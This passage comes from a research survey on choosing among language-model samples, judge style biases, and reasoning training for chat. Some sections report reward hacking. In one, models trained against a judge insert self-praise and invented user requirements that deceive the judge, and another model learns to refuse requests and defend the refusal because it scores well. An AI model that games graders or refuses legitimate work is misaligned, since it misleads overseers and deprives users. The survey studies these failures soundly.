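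Another remedy is soft best-of-N, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies. The system draws a reply at random but gives higher-scoring replies a better chance, so one overrated reply isn't always chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests the idea on models that control robots, with 75 candidates at a time. It helped modestly, and the best setting depended on the type of error and on whether safety or task success mattered more.

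Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, combine best-of-N with voting. They noticed that best-of-N is often unreliable in a useful way. On one multiple-choice mathematics question, a single sample was right 30% of the time, and best-of-N was right more often but never reached 80%, however large the pool. If the system could repeat best-of-N many times and take a vote, it would almost always get this question right. Repeating it with fresh samples would be expensive, so they reuse the same ones:

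1. Draw N samples and score each once.
2. Pick m of them at random, with replacement, and record the answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. Repeat the second step many times, such as 10,000.
4. Return the answer recorded most often.

Suppose we draw nine samples for the laundry problem. The highest-scoring sample gives 50, the next two give 100, and the other six give 200 because they don't subtract David's laundry. Best-of-nine returns 50 and a majority vote returns 200. With m = 3, the recorded answer is 50 about 30% of the time, 100 about 41% and 200 about 30%, so this method returns the correct answer, 100.

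The value of m must be well below N. If m equals N, the highest-scoring sample appears in about 63% of the draws and wins each of them, so the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues give a procedure for choosing m automatically. Their method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, model and reward model, with no extra samples or scores. But it works only when the final answers are short and a program can count them. Using it on the horse question would require grouping replies by meaning, which has its own problems.

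### Looking for evidence instead of reading replies

These remedies make better use of a weak score, whereas *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the selector more information. The paper uses five benchmarks of professional work, in which agents write reports, fill in spreadsheets or change code. For each task, an agent made ten attempts, and the same model then chose one without seeing the reference answers or the grading criteria.

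The method first looks for claims on which the attempts disagree. Suppose the task is to find a company's revenue in 2025. Two attempts give 100 million dollars, based on a draft report, and a third gives 120 million dollars, based on the final report. One copy of the model checks the files and finds that the final report replaced the draft. A second copy checks the claims that all the attempts share and finds that the currency should be euros. A third copy reviews the evidence and picks the attempt with the fewest important faults.

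The table gives average scores across the five benchmarks.

| How the system chooses among ten attempts | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no selection | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Best-of-N with a judge | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Tournament of paired comparisons | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| Judge with access to the files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
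| Perfect selection | 62.7 | 63.1 |

For Gemini, ordinary best-of-N gained only 0.1 points, although perfect selection from the same ten attempts would have gained 15.5 points under the same graders. The attempts therefore differed in graded quality, and the selector was the reason for the small gain. VeriHarness gained 4.4 points with the same model, about half from access to the files and the rest from the instructions about what to check.

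Even so, VeriHarness captured only 28% of the possible gain for Gemini and 30% for Claude. Some of the rest may be impossible to capture, because perfect selection uses the grader's own scores and so benefits from the grader's mistakes.

Selection also helped more when the attempts varied. On one benchmark, Claude's selected attempts scored 6.1 points above average when the ten attempts disagreed, but only 0.6 points above when they agreed. Agreement didn't reliably indicate correctness, since 34% of the values that all ten attempts shared were wrong. For disputed claims, at least one attempt was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

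Correcting the chosen attempt with the evidence raised the averages further, to 53.4 for Gemini and 56.1 for Claude. Merging the attempts into a new document without checking them reached only 49.9 and 52.3. Merging therefore also works less well without a reliable way to identify correct claims.

A flat best-of-N result on chat could have the same cause, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the samples are too alike unless someone has measured how much a better selector could gain. The remedy may work less well on chat. The tasks here come with files that can resolve disagreements between answers, and most of the graders check a list of requirements or compare values. A selector could look up the price of hay for the horse question, but it has no file showing whether the reader would enjoy owning a horse.

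### When the selector and the grader share tastes

A higher judged score doesn't prove that the selector picked better replies, because the selector and the grader may both be biased toward a trait unrelated to quality, such as a confident tone.

Suppose this shared taste is unrelated to quality. Let σ_q be the within-prompt spread in quality, and σ_t the spread in the grader's log-odds that comes from the taste. If the selector's scores have correlations r_q with quality and r_t with the taste, then

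true gain = r_q · σ_q · e_N

judged gain = (r_q · σ_q + r_t · σ_t) · e_N

With eight samples and invented values of 0.3 for both spreads, 0.1 for r_q and 0.6 for r_t, the true gain is 0.04, which would give a win rate of 51% against single samples. The judged gain is 0.30, which gives 57%. A developer would see a seven-point improvement, of which six points came from the shared taste.

The experiment by Gao and colleagues includes the extreme case, in which the selector also grades its own picks. As the number of samples grew, the selector's scores kept rising after the true quality of its picks had begun to fall, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have drawn far too many samples.

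Using a different model as the grader helps only if its preferences also differ. Most reward models and judges are trained on similar data, and many are built on the same few models. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank replies from the model they were built on somewhat higher than other reward models do. This bias can distort a choice among samples from several models, but not among samples from one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that models trained to score well with one judge could also score well with other judges without giving better replies.

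An independent check would use evidence from neither the selector nor the grader. For the horse question, a riding instructor could list in advance the costs, risks and questions that good advice should cover. The instructor would then mark the selected reply and a random sample from the same pool, without knowing which was which. Ordinary voters would be a weaker check, because they may share some of the judge's tastes.

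The check is easier for code. About half of Arena-Hard's hard prompts involve programming, and a developer could write tests for some of them and hide the tests from the selector. If best-of-N raises the win rate on these prompts but the selected programs pass no more tests than random samples, the judge is probably rewarding something other than working code.

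## How far style moves judges and voters

A selector and a grader might share preferences about length, formatting and tone. To measure how much these features influence verdicts, some researchers fit a regression to votes on real replies, while others edit a reply and check whether the verdict changes.

### Votes on real replies

In 2024, the small model GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. In the blog post *Does style matter?*, LMSYS, the research group behind the site, examines whether presentation was the reason. LMSYS added four style measurements to the site's Bradley-Terry fit, the same kind of adjustment Arena-Hard makes for its judge. Each coefficient gives the change in the log-odds of winning for one unit of a normalised style difference.

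| What the regression includes | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than the other style features. When two models are otherwise equal, a reply that is one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time. A reply with one standard deviation more bold text wins only 50.5% of the time.

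The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length. Long replies probably contain more lists, so when the regression omits length, the coefficient for lists includes some of length's effect. It can also include the effects of anything else the regression omits, such as the quality of an explanation.

Even modest coefficients moved some models many places, because many models had similar scores. With all four adjustments, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, while the top model stayed first. For at least one model, Claude 3 Opus, formatting mattered more than length. Adjusting for formatting alone moved it to 8th, while adjusting for length alone moved it only to 14th.

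In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the regression. (LMArena is a later name for the same site, now called Arena.) Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the tone of each reply on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a coefficient of +0.029 and a negative tone −0.043, while emoji made almost no difference.

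Raw win rates can mix the effects of tone and content. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which fits a taste for enthusiasm, but very negative replies also beat negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena's examples suggest that correctness may explain the second result. The very negative example correctly rejects a nonsensical question about when Egypt crossed the Golden Gate Bridge, while the negative example is a mildly irritated reply that gets a riddle wrong.

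Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. That same month, LMArena said that Meta had customised this version of Maverick to optimise for human preference, according to a post by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the version without this optimisation did significantly worse on LMArena. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

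Voters elsewhere also favour longer replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally offers users two replies and asks them to choose. Replies 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and replies 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th. Adjusting for formatting instead moved OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th. o3 often didn't use markdown, which the application displays as formatted text.

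The size of these effects depends on the task. In July 2025, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported that style coefficients were fairly stable over time. But a month later the site stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style by default, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026 it added corrections for two biases in votes from a new kind of comparison, which appears during a conversation with one model. Voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies.

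### Changing the style or the facts

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) edited replies that a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters had given to Arena-Hard prompts, then had GPT-4o mini judge them again. They made one set of replies wrong by changing one important fact in each. For the other sets, GPT-4o mini rewrote each reply without changing or removing any factual claims. The last column shows what each loss would mean for a model that started at 50%.

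| Edit | Loss, as a share of the original score | Score after the edit, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, with no unusual words | 8% | 46% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% | 43.5% |
| As short as possible | 63% | 18.5% |
| Sarcastic and irritating | 96% | 2% |

The judge penalised a sarcastic tone much more than a factual error. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a changed fact may affect one sentence while a sarcastic rewrite affects nearly all of them. The judge may also have missed many of the errors. That would still be a problem for aggregation, because the judge couldn't reward a combined answer for correcting them.

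Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate replies on five criteria. Across models, the style rating correlated with the overall verdict at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness. These correlations are weaker evidence than the edits, since a judge might give a high style rating to whichever reply it already prefers.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests reward models on style and correctness together. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, each of about 1,330 prompts comes with three good replies and three bad ones. Each set has a concise reply, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one in markdown. The benchmark compares every good reply with every bad one, giving nine pairs per prompt. In the three "easy" pairs the good reply has the more elaborate style, in the three "normal" pairs the styles match, and in the three "hard" pairs the bad reply is more elaborate. A reward model that always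 chose the more elaborate reply would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the benchmark to test a method for removing biases from reward models.

Repeated text can lower a judge's opinion of a reply. Some models keep going after their final answer and repeat a sentence or the whole question and answer. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, call this "echo". They added it to answers to BIG-Bench Hard questions by appending the question and answer three times, then asked OpenAI's o3 which of two answers was more likely to be correct.

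When both answers were right or both were wrong, o3 chose the first answer 65% of the time before any edit. Adding echo to the first answer lowered this to 29%, and adding it to the second raised it to 81%, a difference of 52 points. When only one answer was right, the same edits made a difference of 7 points (95% interval −6 to 21). The judge relied much more on correctness when only one answer was correct, although the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate effect of echo.

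Remeli and Hardt also had a smaller judge, gpt-oss-20b, compare the answers of 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks with known answers. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so style could have decided the judge's choice. Even so, the judge's rankings were close to those based on accuracy. On four of the five benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order, and adjusting for length and formatting changed little. Remeli and Hardt left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which made a small bias less likely to reorder the rest. This may explain why the effect was small here when the movements on Chatbot Arena were large.

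### Small edits that change the meaning

A judge that ignored style could still be poor if it also missed changes in content. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used edits to short scientific claims to test whether judges react to style and whether they miss changes in content. Some edits changed only the formatting, word order or level of formality. Others made the claim go further than its evidence, for instance by dropping "may" from "may improve performance in this basin" or by extending the claim to all basins. Three people independently checked whether each edit changed the claim.

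Seven judges graded the sentences. Chen and colleagues then turned the grades into verdicts, setting each judge's threshold so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the harmless edits and only 32% of the edits that changed the meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge, changed its verdict after 56% of the edits that changed the meaning.

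The judges responded to 45% of edits that widened a claim by strengthening a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but to only 21% of edits that made one more confident by removing a hedge such as "may". These results come from single sentences about science, so the rates for full chat replies may differ.

### How well form predicts preferences

Chen and colleagues also measured how often a program can predict a dataset's preferences from form alone. Their simple predictors used features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short sequences of characters, without assessing whether a reply was right. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

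| Dataset | Where its preferences come from | Accuracy from form alone |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 54.7% |

Chen and colleagues say their range of 55% to 67% covers five datasets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single replies and has no comparable figure. RM-Bench came closest to chance, which suggests that deliberately varying style helps.

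RewardBench's designers tried to keep reward models from scoring well just by choosing the longer reply, but they overcorrected. The preferred reply was shorter in 59.7% of pairs, so a reward model that always chose the shorter reply would beat chance.

The 67.4% for MT-Bench doesn't mean that style decided two thirds of the votes. A coin toss would match half of them, and style can predict a vote without causing it. If careful replies tend to be longer, a voter who judges only care and accuracy will often choose the longer reply. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether voters were rewarding length itself.

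This may explain an apparent conflict with *Reliability without Validity*, which found almost no bias towards longer replies on MT-Bench. All 21 judges scored below 0.011 on its measure of that bias. The judges may react little to length itself even though length predicts the human votes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes also warn that their result comes from one set of judging instructions and may not apply to others.

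### What the two designs can establish

A regression on real votes covers differences between replies in roughly the proportions in which they actually occur. But like Arena-Hard's style control, it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the content that makes a reply longer, such as step-by-step reasoning, which is LMSYS's example.

Editing one feature of a reply gives stronger evidence of what causes a preference, because the rest of the reply is supposed to stay the same. But it doesn't show how often that feature decides real comparisons. Sarcasm had the largest effect in Feuer and colleagues' test, but it rarely matters in practice because few chat models reply sarcastically. Length probably matters more overall because nearly every pair of replies differs in length.

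Remeli and Hardt also measured how often echo occurs, which is unusual. Exactly one answer contained echo in 47% of the BIG-Bench Hard comparisons where both answers were right or both were wrong. Echo is probably much less common in ordinary chat replies.

Edits can also fail to separate length from content. Chen and colleagues tried to lengthen sentences without changing what they claimed, but the model that wrote the edits kept adding phrases like "as is well known", which make a claim sound better established. For 67% of the padded sentences in the first batch, most annotators thought the claim had changed. Filtering out such phrases cut this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed so often about what counted as a change that Chen and colleagues dropped the padding test.

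### Is style a bias or part of quality?

One view is that style belongs in the score. A heading can help a person deciding whether to buy a horse find the yearly cost without reading six paragraphs. If two replies give the same correct advice, the one that is easier to use is better, and removing the effect of layout from the score would hide that difference.

Appearance can also indicate competence. When Remeli and Hardt kept only the comparisons in which both answers were right or both wrong, the judge's preferences still ranked the models roughly by accuracy. Echo was one reason. Answers that contained it were more often wrong, so a judge could use it as a clue even though the repeated text didn't itself make an answer less correct.

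The opposing view is that good presentation can do harm, because many readers can't check the content and so judge it by its presentation. Someone who has never owned a horse won't know that a confident, neatly formatted estimate of the cost is far too low, and the presentation makes them more likely to act on it. Judge models may not protect much against this, since Chen and colleagues' judges rarely noticed a missing hedge.

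Scale AI also found that its voters tended to favour replies that took longer to load. It suggests that people may associate a wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that something the regression left out could be responsible. If the wait itself won votes, voters were rewarding something other than the quality of the reply.

The two sides often have different comparisons in mind. Layout is a good reason to choose between two correct replies, but not to choose a wrong reply over a correct one. The evidence is mixed on how often that mistake happens. In Remeli and Hardt's study, Echo made little difference to o3 when only one answer was right. In Feuer and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini penalised a wrong fact much less than a change of tone. The judges differ in strength, but the tasks also differ, because o3 had to decide which answer was correct, while the errors shown to GPT-4o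 mini were single facts in longer replies. Most chat errors are more like those single wrong facts.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests whether people share a reward model's preferences. A language model rewrites a reply to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, while keeping the length about the same. For each feature, people choose between the original and the rewrite in 100 pairs. If the reward model prefers the jargon and most people don't, its preference is probably a bias. The test can't detect biases that people share, such as trusting a confident tone.

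### One corrected error and a different layout

Suppose a developer has two equally long replies to "Should I buy a horse?", each in three plain paragraphs. The first wrongly says that a horse costs little to keep after purchase. The second corrects this error and is otherwise identical. A judge compares each reply with a baseline reply that may have a different layout.

We can model the judge's decision as the sum of a lead on content and a lead on style, where the developer's reply wins if the total is above zero. The numbers below are invented. The reply trails the baseline by 1 on content with the error and leads by 1 with the correction.

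| Baseline's layout | Lead on style | Total with the error | Total with the correction | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | −1 | +1 | Loss becomes win |
| Slightly more appealing | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | Loss becomes win |
| Much more appealing | −3 | −4 | −2 | Loses both times |
| Much less appealing | +3 | +2 | +4 | Wins both times |

The correction changes the verdict only when style hasn't already decided the comparison. In the last two rows, the judge gave the correction full credit, but the verdict stayed the same. If the judge misses the error, which the table doesn't cover, the correction adds nothing to the total and can't change the verdict under any layout.

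Over many prompts, a preference for style has to be strong to hide much of a gain. Suppose the correction is worth 0.5 in log-odds and raises the win rate from 44% to 56% when the layouts match. If the baseline has a style advantage of 0.25, about the effect of one unit of length on Chatbot Arena, the win rate rises from 38% to 50%, which is still a gain of about 12 points. With a style advantage of 3, the win rate rises only from 4% to 6%.

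A judge can therefore respond to style and still fully reward better content. A fixed style gap of the size measured on Chatbot Arena would hardly reduce the gain from aggregation. A judge that reacted as strongly as GPT-4o mini did to sarcasm could hide most of the gain, but only if the model and the baseline differed that much in style. A judge that overlooks corrections is a bigger problem for aggregation.

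Comparing the two horse replies directly would remove the problem, because they match in style and differ only in the correction. Style control would solve it only partly. In principle, it gives the correction the same credit whatever the baseline's layout, but when one side wins most of the time, the correction changes few verdicts, which leaves little data for estimating that credit.

### Picking a reply and rewriting it

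Best-of-N usually picks from samples that are similar in style, including length and formatting, because one model wrote them all. Synthesis can change the style much more, as in the long fused reply about the comedian.

Suppose a model's three samples have 380, 400 and 420 tokens, and the baseline has 500. On the relative length measure that Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena use, the middle sample scores −0.11 and the longest sample −0.09. A synthesised reply of 700 tokens scores +0.17.

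Suppose the standard deviation of this measure is 0.25, another invented value, and the middle sample wins half of its comparisons. Based on the Chatbot Arena coefficient of 0.249, picking the longest sample would raise the win rate by 0.6 percentage points. The longer synthesised reply would raise it by about seven points, even if its content were no better.

Selection can affect style more when the samples vary more. If some samples are short refusals and others are full answers, a selector that favours length will change the average reply considerably. A larger N also makes an unusually long sample more likely. Synthesis doesn't have to change the style, since a developer can restrict formatting in the prompt, as in *Thomson*, and add a word limit.

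Answer length can't easily explain why synthesis gains more than selection. With AlpacaEval's length adjustment, GPT-4o mini gained 7.9 points from synthesis and 2.2 from picking one of its three samples. Formatting or tone could still explain some of the difference, since the adjustment doesn't correct for them.

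## What reasoning training adds in chat

If spending extra computation on one long chain of thought also helps much less in chat than in mathematics, the gains may be limited by chat itself or its grading rather than by how systems combine samples.

### Training with a checker

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses problems that a program can mark. The model writes a chain of thought z and then a reply y, and training maximises the average of

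1[y = y*]

where y* is the known answer, so a correct reply earns a reward of 1. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), draws several attempts at each problem and subtracts their average reward from each attempt's own reward. If three of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.375, so each right attempt gets +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

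DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and majority voting raised it further to 86.7%. Voting can therefore add to the gains from long reasoning when answers are checkable.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed several languages, so the final R1 model went through more training stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since its first release, describes two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first used only fixed rules for accuracy, format and consistent language. The second covered general prompts and added reward models trained on preferences.

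Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether training on mathematics also improves chat. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to write a plan before each reply, then trained one copy on mathematics and another on chat prompts with a preference reward. WildBench contains 1,024 real user prompts, and a judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4, giving a score from −100 to 100.

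| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.8% | 29.7% | −1.6 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7% | 28.5% | −1.8 |
| Chat only | 19.4% | 52.3% | 38.1 |
| Both, in equal parts | 24.0% | 39.0% | 33.2 |

Training on mathematics barely changed the chat scores, but the same model improved greatly when it was rewarded for its chat responses. Bhaskar and colleagues also argue that public models trained to reason about mathematics do poorly in chat, but their figures are mixed. One such model, OpenThinker2-7B, scored below the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WildBench but above it on AlpacaEval 2 (47.7 against 37.1) and Arena-Hard (17.5 against 10.0).

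### Replacing the checker with a reward model

For chat prompts, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the checker with a reward model. Their method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), maximises the average score the reward model gives to replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chat models on preferences, maximises the same score but without a chain of thought.

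| Method | Writes a chain of thought first | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | Yes | A program that checks the answer |
| RLHF | No | A reward model |
| RLMT | Yes | A reward model |

On the horse question, an RLMT model might first list the costs, the rider's experience and the option of leasing, plan the order, and then write its advice. The reward model scores only the advice. When it also scored the plan in one test, the Arena-Hard score fell from 15.9 to 9.2.

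Training used about 7,500 prompts from real conversations, eight replies per prompt, and a reward model with eight billion parameters. Most of the models first learned to plan by imitating 6,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Others, called "Zero" models, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each thinking model had a baseline that went through the same training, except that the plans were removed from the Gemini replies. The same reward model scored both models' output. The table gives the thinking model's lead over its baseline, in points.

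| Starting model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.9 | +5.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.1 | +3.0 | +6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +8.4 | +13.1 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +8.9 | +8.9 | +4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Zero | +12.0 | +4.2 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Zero | +8.8 | +5.6 | +2.0 |

Bhaskar and colleagues summarise the gains as 3 to 7 points across the three benchmarks. The average lead on Arena-Hard was only 2.7 points, but the scores there were low, which makes gains in points look small. Qwen2.5-7B's 6-point lead, from 13.1% to 19.1%, is a shift of 0.45 in log-odds. The same shift would raise a score from 50% to 61%.

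Preference training had a much larger effect than thinking. In the four pairs that started with Gemini's examples, reinforcement learning raised the non-thinking models' average chat score by 19 points. The thinking models led them by 4.0 points before reinforcement learning and by 5.7 points after it, so imitating Gemini's plans may account for much of the final lead. Imitation can't explain the Zero models' lead, because they never saw those plans.

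### Checking the gain from thinking

Longer replies probably don't explain the thinking model's advantage. Reinforcement learning lengthened replies by about 170 words with thinking and 166 without. The AlpacaEval scores adjust for length, and the Arena-Hard scores adjust for length and formatting. The thinking model also added fewer bullet points than the model trained without thinking. However, it more often praised its own reply or ended by offering further help, and neither benchmark adjusts for that.

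Bhaskar and colleagues also ranked replies to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written them. The thinking model beat its non-thinking counterpart 62% of the time. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 74%, so the result only weakly supports the judges' verdicts.

The benefit of planning depended on training. Asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan before replying, without training it to do so, lowered its AlpacaEval score from 42.0 to 21.8. The trained eight-billion-parameter model normally wrote about 260 tokens of planning. Forcing it to write more than 512 raised its scores from 38.1 to 42.7 on WildBench, from 15.9 to 17.2 on Arena-Hard and from 52.3 to 52.6 on AlpacaEval. Cutting it off before 128 tokens lowered all three scores, perhaps partly because the plans were incomplete.

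The reward model mattered more than the thinking. The thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.0 on the three chat benchmarks when trained with a strong reward model and 14.8 when trained with a weak one. Thinking added about six points in both cases. A weak reward model therefore limits training much as a weak selector limits best-of-N.

Preference training also made the model worse at following checkable instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 75.6 to 57.1 with thinking and to 61.2 without it. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the reward model doesn't reliably detect whether a reply obeys instructions such as avoiding commas. Pyatkin and colleagues found the opposite trade-off when they trained with rewards from constraint checkers, which raised IFEval scores and lowered AlpacaEval scores.

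### More reasoning from the same model

Some developers let users turn reasoning on or off, or choose how much effort the model makes, so tests can vary reasoning without training another model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* lists Arena-Hard scores for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at two effort settings. High effort raised its score from 77.4 to 81.2 on hard prompts and from 77.9 to 79.8 on creative writing. The gain on hard prompts is 0.23 in log-odds, not much more than the 0.17 in the earlier worked example of best-of-eight with a weak selector.

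Human voters saw little benefit from extended thinking in everyday chat. Scale AI's 2025 ranking included three Claude models, each with and without it. Before any adjustment for style, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 each ranked the same either way, while Sonnet 4 ranked lower with thinking. In direct comparisons, the thinking versions did better on difficult prompts, but there were too few of these to affect the overall result. Coding and reasoning together made up 16% of the prompts.

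After Scale AI's adjustments, the thinking versions were 26 to 42 rating points behind. But those adjustments control for loading time, which thinking nearly always increases. The regression may therefore attribute some of the benefit of thinking to the wait, just as length control can remove credit for useful detail.

Arena's *Studying the Frontier* also suggests that prompt difficulty matters. Using votes up to December 2025, it compares 139 models' ratings on expert prompts with their ratings on general ones. The median thinking model rated 15 points higher on expert prompts, and the median non-thinking model rated 9 points lower. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception, gaining 85 points without thinking and 52 with it. These figures measure how a model's rating changes between the two sets of prompts, so they don't show whether thinking helps or hurts on either set.

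Many chat prompts need little reasoning. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes OptimalThinkingBench, a benchmark with 72 domains in which reasoning brings little or no benefit, for example on simple factual questions.

The most popular chat models nevertheless use a lot of reasoning. On the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) for November 22, the top nine entries all ran at settings labelled High, xHigh or Max. The same models might also lead at lower settings, so the ranking doesn't measure what the extra effort contributes. First place was also only 25 points above ninth, which corresponds to winning about 54% of votes between the two.

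### High scores from replies that deceive the judge

A judge model can also use extra reasoning to produce better rewards. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tests this by treating the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the true standard of quality. It uses those verdicts to train smaller judges, some that reason before grading and some that don't, and then uses the judges' grades as rewards for training chat models.

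When the chat models were trained with judges that didn't reason, their scores from those judges kept rising, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. This over-optimisation also affects selection from large pools of answers. With reasoning judges, both scores rose. One eight-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared replies in pairs, scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, both with style control. OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 92.4% and 86.8%.

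The Llama model was still well short of o3 in quality. Its replies included text meant for the judge, which praised the reply and misrepresented the user's request by inventing requirements. GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard, tended to treat these requirements as real and mark down the other reply for missing them. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that scored one reply at a time, learned to refuse requests and then defend the refusal. It scored 89.6% on creative writing but only 39.1% on hard prompts.

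Style control can't correct for this, because it measures length and formatting, not false statements about the task. Adding warnings to the instructions for gpt-oss-120b didn't work either. Testing the training judges on ordinary replies didn't reveal the problem, because training eventually produces replies unlike any in such a test. The largest non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the smallest successful reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet training with the two judges led to opposite results.

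A high Arena-Hard score is therefore weak evidence of quality when a developer has trained a model against a similar judge, unless someone has also checked the replies by reading them or in another way. Bhaskar and colleagues' results are less suspect because they trained for only 120 steps, with smaller batches, whereas the Llama model that learned to refuse requests didn't improve quickly until 700 to 1,000 steps. Readers in a blind comparison also leaned towards their thinking model.

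Best-of-N is much less likely than training to find such tricks. If a model writes a certain kind of deceptive reply once in a million samples, a pool of eight will contain one about eight times in a million, whereas training can make that reply the model's usual answer.

### Ten models and human voters

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark results with human votes on models trained from the same base model. Ten AI agents each had six days and up to 1,000 hours of GPU time to turn NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning into an assistant, using data and methods they chose themselves. People then asked questions and voted between two unnamed models.

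The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the human ratings, before any adjustment for style. A value of 1 means that the measure and the ratings rank the ten models in the same order.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| WildBench | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 0.85 |
| Median length of the model's answers | 0.78 |
| AIME 2026, competition mathematics | 0.10 |
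| HMMT 2026, competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With only ten models, correlations between about −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance. The correlations for the two chat benchmarks are well above that range, so their judges evidently respond to much of what voters like. But length alone ordered the models almost as well as Arena-Hard did. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes overall, and its share rose from 57% when the lengths were similar to 81% when one answer was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Longer answers may also have been more complete.

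These ten models were as much as 365 rating points apart, so a correlation of 0.85 also doesn't show that Arena-Hard can detect a small gain from aggregation.

The agent Muse Spark 1.3 trained its model on long reasoning traces. That model had by far the best AIME score of the ten, 66.7%, compared with 21.7% for NVIDIA's own chat version with reasoning switched off. But voters ranked Muse Spark's model eighth of the ten. Huang, Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning for longer before a short final answer can raise a benchmark score and lower human ratings.

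Part of the problem was a limit of 2,048 new tokens per answer. In 8.6% of the model's answers, the reasoning reached the limit and the site forced a final reply. But the model also came ninth on Arena-Hard and last on WildBench, where it could use far more tokens, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. This is only one model, so the cause could be its training data rather than long reasoning in general.

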